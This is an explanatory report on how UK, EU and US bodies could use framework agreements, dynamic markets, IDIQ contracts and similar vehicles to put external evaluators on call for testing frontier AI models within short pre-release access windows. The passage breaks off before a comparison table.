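# Framework agreements and indefinite-delivery contracts for on-call AI model testing

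## Why AI institutes want outside testers on call

A framework agreement lets a public body choose suppliers and settle terms in advance, so it can place orders later without running a full tender each time. US federal agencies do much the same with indefinite-delivery contracts. Governments have long bought consultancy, repairs and laboratory work this way. Procurement officials call any standing arrangement of this kind a vehicle.

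Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that examine the most capable AI models, sometimes before the developer releases them. An institute testing a model before release has a limited access window, the time between the day it gets the model and the last day on which its findings can still affect the release. Some tests need people the institute does not employ, so it may want to hire external evaluators, which are firms, non-profits or university teams outside government that build or run tests of AI models. An ordinary public purchase takes months. A framework agreement or indefinite-delivery contract with suppliers already in place might cut the wait to days, but that depends partly on procurement law and partly on factors outside it.

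### The three buyers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, studies what advanced models can do and how well developers' safeguards hold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's staff have identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations. The institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists this lack of power as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

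Events in autumn 2026 lent the warning some support. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) recounts September press reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. UK AISI wrote in a public letter the same month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Still, a buyer in this position cannot tell a supplier in spring which model will need testing in autumn, or whether any will. The government has since proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies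 and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the clause as too broad. Unless Parliament passes a similar measure, access depends on the companies' agreement.

The American counterpart is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. President Trump's June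 2026 executive order on advanced models kept the system voluntary. Its provisions expressly may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST was using the new name on its website by the next day. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI as the same technologies that the statutory definition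 of AI already covers, and that agencies need not revise existing contracts. Contracts for testing "AI" therefore did not lapse or shrink, but anyone searching for the centre's purchases has to look under both sets of terms.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a different legal position because it supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model, either to check the developer's compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or to the source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. It may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. But the Act's duties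 apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so the power suits tests of released models better than tests inside an access window. For early access, the AI Office, too, probably depends on what a developer will agree to.

### What external evaluators supply

UK AISI gave a fairly plain account of its wants in February 2025, when it invited suppliers to an event in London. In DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), a notice from the purchasing team that served the institute's parent department, the institute asked for suppliers in five fields:

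- building evaluations that elicit responses from AI models
- running studies with human participants
- building research infrastructure, such as cyber ranges (simulated networks in which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone) and tools for AI agents
- capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give, if necessary by training it further
- technical and governance research on ways to reduce the risks

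Studies with human participants are the clearest example of why an institute needs outside testers. Researchers give novices a task, let some of them use an advanced model, and compare the two groups' results. The difference is the "uplift" that the model provides. An institute can't use permanent staff as the novices, because they would no longer be novices after the first study.

In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the institutes lack depth of expertise. CAISSI has a chemical and biological team and a cyber team, and both work with experts elsewhere in government, in industry and among evaluators, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. But a small team cannot cover every specialism. An expert who can judge whether a model's answer on a synthesis route would help someone make one class of dangerous substance may not be able to judge this for another class. At the end of September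 2026, the NIST page listed six teams, and none of them was hiring.

Testing also takes labour beyond writing questions. More and more models act as agents that take many steps on their own, and a test that checks only the final result can miss mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an evaluator has to look at the entire set of steps to see whether the agent made a serious mistake. That takes hours of skilled reading within the access window, after the model has produced its output.

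CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's count. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. On either figure, the American centre needs outside help more but has much less money to pay for it.

Developers increasingly hire their own evaluators, which raises the question of why a government should hire any. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, put a version of that question to the Associated Press. One reason is that the leading companies can limit the access of the evaluators they hire, or drop the evaluations. An evaluator on a government contract reports to the government, and the developer cannot cancel the contract, though it can still refuse access to the model.

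### Building a test and running a test

When an institute buys an evaluation, it may be paying someone to build a test in advance or to run one on a particular unreleased model. Building a test includes writing the questions, constructing the cyber range, designing the protocol for a human study, and trying the result on models that are already public.

AI institutes rarely need to order the building of new tests at short notice. An institute knows months ahead that it will want, for example, a better test of whether models help with chemical weapons, so it can run an ordinary tender. The supplier does not need access to any secret model. Sometimes the institute does not have to buy anything. For example, Scale AI built a chemistry test under a research agreement with CAISSI, which FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

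Running a test is urgent, and it gives the evaluator access to a model that the developer has shown to almost nobody. Not every run needs an outsider, though. Once a contractor has delivered an automated set of questions or a working cyber range, the institute's own engineers can often use it to test a new model, and CAISSI has a team whose tasks include infrastructure for quick-turnaround evaluations. The case for on-call evaluators is strongest where people are part of the test, such as in expert attempts to break a model's safeguards, human studies, skilled elicitation, and the reading of long records of an agent's actions.

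Many projects combine work that can be done in advance with work that requires access to the model. In a human study, the contractor can write the protocol, obtain ethical approval and recruit volunteers before any model arrives, leaving only the sessions and the analysis for the access window. If an institute buys the whole study as one urgent order after access begins, this slow preparation uses up the window. An institute that buys only the preparation still needs a lawful way to start the sessions on the day the model arrives.

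### How a public body normally buys a service

In an ordinary procurement, officials first write down what work they want, to what standard and by when, and how they will compare the offers. Finance and legal staff approve it. The buyer then advertises, and suppliers read the documents, ask questions, work out a price and write their bids. A panel scores the bids against the criteria in the advertisement, and the buyer announces a winner. Work starts only after losing bidders have had a chance to challenge the decision.

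Some of these steps have legal minimum lengths. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a buyer running a larger competition must normally allow at least 25 days for bids if it publishes all the documents at once and takes bids electronically. After announcing the award, it must wait eight working days before signing the contract, and a legal challenge in that time stops it from signing. Together, the two periods take about five weeks. Writing, approvals and scoring add more time, and for technical work they usually take longer than the statutory periods.

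US law works similarly. For larger purchases, an agency generally gives 15 days' notice before requesting offers, then allows at least 30 days for replies, with shorter periods for commercial services. A disappointed bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, which has 100 days to decide. If the protest is prompt, work normally stops until the decision.

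These delays give suppliers equal notice, let newcomers compete with firms the buyer already knows, and make it possible to challenge favouritism. But they can outlast the time an agency has to test a model before its wider release. Trump's June order envisages participating developers giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, as Mondaq reported in *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. An agency that opened a standard competition at the start of that period would still be waiting for offers after 30 days.

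### The proposal and its five conditions

An AI institute can foresee that it will want outside testers and roughly which skills they will need, even if it cannot foresee which model they will test or when. Most of the slow steps in a purchase depend only on the skills, so a framework agreement or indefinite-delivery contract lets the institute complete those steps early. When it gets access to a model, it only has to issue an order.

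Part of this idea already has support in Washington. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists recommended that the Department of Defense appoint certain research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors in the government's testing of advanced models. The federation conceded that another assessor would add time and cost, but replied that these centres already work under defence contracts and have the secure facilities and technical staff. Existing contracts do remove one delay, but they do not guarantee that the centres' experts would be free in a given week or that a developer taking part voluntarily would accept them.

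The reasoning yields a fast order, while the institute needs a fast test. Getting from the order to the test takes five conditions.

1. **A vehicle exists whose scope covers the test.** A buyer cannot use a vehicle for work outside the description for which suppliers competed. Acquaintance is no substitute: UK AISI told suppliers that attending its 2025 event would not pre-qualify them or put them on any approved list.
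2. **The institute can lawfully place the order inside the access window.** Some vehicles let the buyer go straight to one supplier. Others require a short contest among the suppliers already on the vehicle, which uses up days.
3. **A qualified evaluator is available.** A supplier's name on a vehicle does not mean that its specialists are idle. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both been promoting the use of independent evaluators, so an institute may find its preferred team at work for a developer.
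4. **The institute can commit the money.** Someone with authority over a budget has to approve the sum before the order binds anyone, and for a centre with $10 million a year a single human study could be a serious expense.
5. **The developer and the security rules admit that evaluator.** An institute's own permission to use a model need not extend to its contractors. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finished its voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the text, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, so outsiders could not see what it provided for contractors.

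If any of these conditions fails, a fast order does not produce a fast test. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about six times in ten. Procurement officials can do much to secure the first two by writing a broad scope and choosing the right ordering procedure, and they can pay to improve the third. The fourth depends on a finance department, and the fifth depends largely on the developer, which has no duty in the UK or the US to provide the model.

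Even with all five in place, the test has to fit into the time the developer allows with the model. A week of attempts to break the model's safeguards may fit where a study with hundreds of volunteers does not, however early the institute places the order. The benefit of cutting a month from procurement therefore depends on how many days of access the developer gives.

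## How long pre-release access lasts

The pre-release access window ends on the last day when a finding could still change the release, though testers may keep their accounts well after that. CAISI's agreements with developers, for example, also cover assessment after release, so its access can continue after the window ends.

The notice period is separate from the access period and runs from the day a developer tells the institute that a model is coming to the day the institute gets access. The institute can use those days to draft an order and find out which specialists are free, but it can't test the model yet.

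The access window has to be long enough for the evaluators to run the tests and the institute to report. Reporting should end some days before the window closes so that the developer has time to respond. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual cycle as testing, then fixes, then more testing before the developer decides on release. A problem found on the last day may delay a release, but it leaves no time in the window for a fix and a retest.

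A simple formula shows how these periods interact. Let W be the working days in the window, n the days of notice, o the days needed to place an order, s the days needed to give evaluators their accounts and instructions, and r the days for reporting. If the institute starts the order as soon as it has notice, the time left for testing is:

T = W − max(0, o − n) − s − r

If there is no advance notice of access, each day spent on ordering leaves one less day for testing. Ordering faster adds no testing time once the notice period is as long as the ordering process.

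A shorter access period does not reduce the time evaluators need. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance. Evaluators generally deal with variance by repeating runs, which takes more days.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they support work in classified settings. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part, but its announcement does not mention contractors. The developers supply models with reduced safeguards, which saves time because testers can measure what a model can do without first getting past its refusals.

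The announcement does not give the number of days that pre-release access lasts. NIST described the agreements as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That flexibility probably suits a developer whose release date keeps moving, but it does not give a procurement officer a fixed period to plan around.

MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The original agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. With the May agreements, all five leading American developers were taking part voluntarily. CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,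 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 gives a rough idea of how often an institute might need help. The count averages about two a month over the 21 months since the first agreements, though it includes models already on the market. An institute working at that rate would sometimes have two models to test at once.

UK AISI seems to have had no access to some models in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld them. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request to withhold models from the British, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If both reports are right, UK AISI could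 not have had those models tested in the meantime under any ordering procedure. Access can also return with little warning, as the reversal shows, and an institute with evaluators on call is better placed to use it.

### The American limit of 30 days

President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, specifies a period of up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive a model (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The period applies to "covered frontier models", and the order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework along these lines.

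The order's "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If an institute keeps its access after that, it may have more than 30 days to produce findings that could affect the public release.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. A model that worried biologists but fell below the cyber threshold would not be covered, so CAISI would have to rely on its own agreement with the developer.

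A draft from May gave 90 days of pre-release access. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that many AI companies preferred a shorter review because models were developing so quickly. The cut matters for procurement because, under the draft, an agency could have opened a standard competition on the first day and still had about half the period left for scoring, award and testing after the bids came in.

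The framework might set a shorter period, or a minimum, but outsiders cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the questions this left open in *The Many Open Questions*. One is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which would matter to UK AISI regardless of what the administration has said since.

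The management of the American system is also changing. The White House plans to bring three senior CAISSI officials under its direction after coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from October to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, so the 30-day figure could change in early 2027.

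### Two releases in 2026

Public dates for two models allow a rough estimate of how long a government had, or could have had, access to each before its wide release. Both estimates are inferred from those dates, not stated test periods.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June 2026 but, at the US government's request, gave it to a small group of trusted partners instead. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Only seven of the 12 days were working days for federal staff, because of two weekends and the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI had also shown the government the model's capabilities before 26 June, so officials may have had access for longer. It is unclear whether anyone spent the 12 days testing.

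Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected companies and governments for at least 25 days. It announced the model's hacking abilities in April, and Gold reported that in the last week of May it was still promising to release the model to all customers "in the coming weeks". The 25-day minimum assumes the latest possible announcement date, 30 April. Anthropic gave the companies and governments access so that they could prepare their defences, rather than to evaluate the model. The estimate does not account for when any particular government got access.

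On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group, argues that OpenAI must have had this in mind two weeks later, and that the administration now in effect runs a licensing system. The order expressly disclaims any such power. But if the group is right about the practice, American officials can extend pre-release access by asking the developer to wait, and CAISI may have more time than its agreements suggest. That time would still be limited, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the company was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. UK AISI has no comparable influence over an American release.

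### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a developer does not have to wait for a pre-release access period to begin. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

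Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company uses a model internally. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by querying the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing still holds, because an evaluator present during training can report a problem while the developer has months to deal with it.

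Anthropic has begun to meet its commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. It pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

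OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped OpenAI would treat this first phase as a step towards the full commitment.

None of this directly lengthens a government's window, because the developers are giving access to the evaluators and not to the institutes. But if a developer agreed, an embedded team could save an institute time by starting a government test on the first morning, with its accounts and security checks already in place. This would bring s in the formula close to zero.

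The institute would then be hiring people who depend on the developer for access, and perhaps for pay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection also applies to how long access lasts, since an open-ended window that the developer can close at will is no more secure than a short one.

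### Access on demand in the EU

In the EU, the Commission can request access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, and it must set a deadline for the developer to provide it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the model's internal testing and safeguards. It can arrange for outside experts during those talks, before any deadline applies.

The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The test depends partly on the computing power used in training, so a developer may know well before release whether a model will meet it.

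The Commission can also act after release. Under Article 93 it may require a developer to reduce a risk, and it may restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. An AI Office that chooses when to ask for access can take several weeks to select an evaluator, so it needs a fast ordering procedure less than the British and American institutes do, but the public may be using the model in the meantime.

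### A window of 15 working days

An example can show what a given ordering procedure would achieve. An institute gets access to an unreleased model on a Monday for 15 working days, until the Friday of the third week. It wants an outside biology red-team, specialists who try to get dangerous biological help from the model, including by getting round its safeguards. The work is worth about £200,000 in the UK or $250,000 in the US.

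The table compares the case with the other periods. The working-day counts for the order and its draft are based on a Monday start and no public holidays.

| Period | Calendar days | Working days | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, preview to reported clearance | 12 | 7 | Delay to a broad release (inferred) |
| Mythos, April to late May | at least 25 | at least 16 | Restricted release (inferred) |
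| June 2026 order | up to 30 | up to 22 | Maximum access before trusted partners |
| May 2026 draft | 90 | 65 | Review period, later cut |
| The assumed case | 19 | 15 | Access window |

Fifteen working days is about twice the GPT-5.6 delay and two-thirds of the order's maximum. It is a plausible middle figure, but two inferred cases and a maximum are not enough to establish an average. Both cases are American, and the concern about Mythos was hacking, so they are weak evidence of how long access would last for a biology test in Britain.

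The price is also an assumption. At a day rate of £1,250, £200,000 would pay for 160 days of specialist time, or ten people for a little over three weeks. For CAISSI, a $250,000 order would take up 2.5 per cent of a $10 million annual budget, so it could not place one for every model it tests.

Suppose the institute gets no advance notice, the specialists need two days to get accounts and instructions, and the institute keeps the last three days for its report. If the institute places the order on the first morning, ten working days are left for testing. If placing the order takes a week, five are left, and if it takes two weeks, none are.

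## The vehicles told apart by what they oblige

The terms the two sides agreed when they set up the vehicle determine whether an institute can place its order on the first morning of the access window and whether the evaluator has to do the work. Some vehicles bind both sides from the start, while others bind neither side until the institute places an order.

Four questions bring out the differences:

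1. Is the vehicle itself a contract? If it is, terms such as price and confidentiality bind the supplier before any order.
2. Must the buyer buy anything? A promise to buy gives the supplier a reason to plan for the work, but it commits public money before anyone knows which model will arrive.
3. Must the supplier accept an order? If not, the evaluator can turn the work down just as the window opens.
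4. Has the buyer already met its legal duty to hold a competition? If not, the contest may use up days of access.

### Frameworks in the UK

The UK has two sets of procurement rules in force. The Procurement Act 2023 governs purchases public bodies have begun since 24 February 2025, while older vehicles remain under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Davies points out in *Frameworks and dynamic markets under the Procurement Act 2023* that the frameworks and purchasing systems under the 2015 regulations differ from the new ones.

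Section 45 of the Act defines a framework as a contract between a public buyer and one or more suppliers that provides for the buyer to award them further contracts. The 2015 regulations used "framework agreement" for an agreement that sets the terms, especially the price, of contracts awarded during a given period. A contract awarded under either is a call-off. A framework above a certain value is itself a public contract, so the main competition comes at the start. The government's *Guidance: Frameworks* (2024) explains that buyers generally award such a framework after a competitive tender.

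A framework must describe the services, set the price or a way of calculating it, estimate the total value, and name the buyers who can use it. The Act does not require buyers to promise a minimum purchase or suppliers to promise to accept call-offs, but the parties can add either promise. If they add neither, the framework sets the terms for any work, but the buyer need not offer any and the supplier need not accept it.

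For each call-off, the Act normally requires a further competition, a short contest among the suppliers already on the framework. A buyer can skip this if the framework has only one supplier, or if it sets out both the core terms of the call-off and an objective way to choose the supplier.

An open framework is a series of frameworks on substantially the same terms, each replacing the one before. The buyer must award a new framework at least once in the first three years, which gives new suppliers a chance to join. After that second award, the buyer must award another at least once every five years, and the whole series ends after eight years. Existing suppliers need not bid again each time, because the buyer can rely on their earlier tenders. If a framework in the series has only one supplier, the series must end within four years of that award.

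### Dynamic purchasing systems and dynamic markets

A dynamic purchasing system (DPS) is an electronic list of suppliers whose qualifications the buyer has checked. Any supplier that meets the conditions can join at any time. The 2015 regulations confined the DPS to purchases commonly available on the market, and it is doubtful whether an expert attack on an unreleased model's safeguards qualifies. The 2023 Act dropped that restriction when it replaced the DPS with the dynamic market.

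Under the Procurement Act 2023, the documents that set up a dynamic market are not a contract, so the buyer does not promise any work and members do not promise to bid. The buyer cannot cap the number of members or change the membership conditions while the market lasts. An institute that later decided its testers needed security clearance would have to put that requirement in individual tenders.

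A buyer awards a contract through a dynamic market by running a competitive flexible procedure, a competition whose stages the buyer designs. Only utilities can send the tender notice to members alone. An institute has to publish the notice, and observers might infer from a sudden public call for biology testers that a new model is coming. If a supplier outside the market responds, the institute must consider any application it makes to join before rejecting it, unless the purchase is so unusually complex that the institute can't do this in time.

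The conditions for joining are fairly favourable to young organisations. A buyer cannot demand audited accounts from a supplier that is not legally required to produce them. It also cannot require suppliers to have insurance in place before it awards a contract, or to have worked for a particular public body. The Act puts the same limits on the conditions for winning call-offs under frameworks.

### RM6200, the UK's list for AI services

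The UK already has a DPS for artificial intelligence (reference RM6200). The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), which buys on behalf of the public sector, runs it. The agency was called Crown Commercial Service until April 2026.

The system opened in September 2020 for an initial 18 months, and the agency has extended it five times. Crown Commercial Service's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2024) put its estimated value at £200 million. The agency's second notice with the same title, published in November 2025, doubled the estimate to £400 million and moved the end date to 23 February 2029, almost eight and a half years after the system opened. Transitional rules don't allow any DPS from the old regime to operate after that date. In both notices, the agency says it is extending the system because officials need time to design a replacement.

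Registration is free and open to any number of suppliers, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Dynamic Purchasing System*. A supplier must meet the selection criteria, hold an identification number from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, and comply with Cyber Essentials, a government standard for basic computer security. A small non-profit could meet these requirements, but it would do better to register before an institute needs its services than during an access window.

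According to GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a buyer logs in, sets filters for the services it needs, and exports a list of the suppliers that match every filter. It then invites those suppliers to bid against a detailed specification. The list is valid for only two working days because new suppliers may join at any point, and after that the buyer has to run the search again. GCA warns that leaving out an eligible supplier could breach the procurement rules.

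An institute therefore cannot use the filters to pick a favourite. It can narrow the list only by asking for capabilities that other suppliers lack. If no filter separates a specialist in AI biology tests from a general software company, the institute has to invite both and tell them apart when it scores their bids.

RM6200 guarantees its members no income, because the 2025 notice rules out any minimum spend, exclusivity or guaranteed volume. The £400 million is an estimate for all the public bodies and charities that use the system. GCA's headings cover consultancy, software, support and medical applications, so an institute would also have to check whether a model test is in scope.

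### Framework contracts at the European Commission

The EU's Financial Regulation governs the European Commission's purchases, and a separate directive covers those of national authorities. Under the regulation, a framework contract is a public contract that sets the terms of later "specific contracts". It normally lasts no more than four years. The Commission holds the main competition before it signs the framework. If the framework includes several suppliers, the Commission awards each specific contract by following a ranking it has already made or by reopening competition among them.

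Signing a framework contract does not commit the Commission to buy anything. Under the Commission's standard terms, however, a supplier's repeated refusals to sign specific contracts can count as a breach. An evaluator could probably turn down one test for the AI Office without much risk, but could not do so repeatedly.

### Which American rules apply

US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced the overhaul in May 2025. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, then posted replacement texts called model deviations. Agencies had 30 days to adopt each one, according to National Law Review, and Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies have done so.

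Formal rulemaking followed in June, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. The second, released on 18 September with comments due by 19 October, covers contract types, GSA Schedules and blanket purchase agreements. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) counts eight of the 12 planned rules as released by then.

A procurement officer may therefore come across the codified FAR, the deviation her agency applies, and a proposal that could replace both. For indefinite-delivery contracts and basic ordering agreements, the model deviation is Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*. Agencies adopt it through their own orders, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did.

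### Indefinite-delivery contracts

Part 16 provides for three types of indefinite-delivery contract. A definite-quantity contract fixes the amount of work but not the dates, so it doesn't suit an institute that can't predict how many models it will test. Under a requirements contract, an agency buys all it needs of one service from one contractor, which must supply it within stated limits. The agency can rely on that evaluator but can't use any other for the same work. An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract leaves the dates open and sets only a minimum and maximum amount of work.

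An IDIQ contract is binding because the agency must order at least a stated minimum and the contractor must supply it. The minimum must be more than nominal, but it should not exceed what the agency is fairly certain to order. Beyond the minimum, the contractor must supply whatever the agency orders, up to a maximum called the ceiling. An order for services is called a task order, and it must fall within the contract's scope, ordering period and ceiling.

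Suppose the American testing centre at NIST signed IDIQ contracts with five evaluators, each with a minimum of $10,000 and a ceiling of $1 million. It would owe them $50,000 in total, or half a per cent of its $10 million annual budget. Each evaluator could receive up to four orders of $250,000, but the centre would pay nothing for capacity above the minimum until it ordered the work. An agency's lawyers would still have to agree that $10,000 was more than nominal for work of this kind.

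The rules favour contracts with several suppliers. An agency can justify a single award if only one contractor can do highly specialised work to the required quality, or if the whole contract is worth no more than the simplified acquisition threshold, which has been $350,000 since October 2025. A contract within that threshold could include only one $250,000 order, so an institute expecting repeated tests would need another justification.

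An agency can send each task order under a single-award contract straight to the contractor. Multiple-award contracts require "fair opportunity", the American form of further competition. The agency must give every contractor a fair opportunity to be considered for each order above the micro-purchase threshold, now $15,000, unless an exception applies.

### GSA Schedules and blanket purchase agreements

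The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, runs the GSA Schedule, a set of contracts with pre-negotiated prices that agencies across government can use. Each supplier has its own contract with GSA. Agencies do not commit in advance to buying anything from the Schedule. GSA's standard terms oblige contractors to accept orders from executive-branch agencies, including NIST, but a contractor can ignore a request for quotes.

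The law treats the Schedule as competitively awarded, but an agency usually still has to compare several suppliers before it places an order. Wiley reports that GSA proposed on 22 September 2026 to move the rules for those comparisons from the FAR to its own supplement.

The proposed FAR rules would also push agencies towards existing vehicles. If the White House's procurement policy office had marked a suitable contract or blanket purchase agreement as "required use", an agency would have to use it unless the head of its contracting activity approved an exception. Such a designation for AI testing could save the NIST centre the work of setting up its own vehicle, but it could also limit the centre to a list without the evaluators it wants.

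A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) works like a charge account. The agency and the supplier settle the terms for repeated purchases, but the agreement is not itself a contract. Obligations arise with each order.

How an agency sets up a BPA affects whether it must seek competition when it places orders. If it chooses one Schedule supplier for a BPA after comparing several, it can generally send orders to that supplier without repeating the comparison. If it has BPAs with several Schedule suppliers, it must consider them again for larger orders. The rewritten FAR also allows BPAs under multiple-award IDIQ contracts. The agency must then give all the contractors a fair opportunity to win the BPA, and give all the BPA holders a fair opportunity to win each order. A free-standing BPA, with no contract beneath it, does not excuse the agency from seeking competition when it buys.

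The September proposal would also cap each purchase under a commercial BPA with one supplier at the simplified acquisition threshold, according to Wiley. For BPAs with several suppliers, it would keep the existing ceiling of $9 million an order, or $15 million in authorised cases. A $250,000 biology red-team exercise would fit under either cap.

### Basic ordering agreements

A basic ordering agreement (BOA) is a written understanding of the terms that would apply to future contracts between an agency and a supplier. It describes the services and sets out how the parties will price and issue orders. Under the FAR, a BOA is not a contract and may not imply any promise of future orders.

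Under a BOA, the contracting officer must also obtain competition under Part 6 of the FAR before issuing each order, as if the BOA did not exist. Part 6 has exceptions for cases such as urgency, and small purchases can follow simpler procedures, but the officer needs a legal basis for each order. Even if an agency advertised for evaluators and chose the best of them before signing BOAs, that selection does not satisfy the duty to compete later orders. This rule matters directly to AI testing because the NIST centre has BOAs of its own.

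*16.703 Basic ordering agreements* (2026), the codified rule in effect since 13 March, has the same wording on competition as the model deviation, the other current version of the FAR, though the deviation dropped a duty to review each BOA every year. The September proposal seems unlikely to change the competition requirement, since none of the main Part 16 changes listed in ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) concerns BOAs.

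A BOA can still save time because the parties can settle confidentiality, rights in the results and day rates months before a model arrives, leaving only the test to describe. Agreed rates matter because work normally can't begin until the order has a price. An officer can authorise an earlier start with a ceiling price, but only if the BOA has adequate procedures for pricing the order soon afterwards or the need is unusually urgent.

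### The four answers compared

The table gives the usual position for each vehicle. "Depends on terms" means that the general rules leave the point to the parties.

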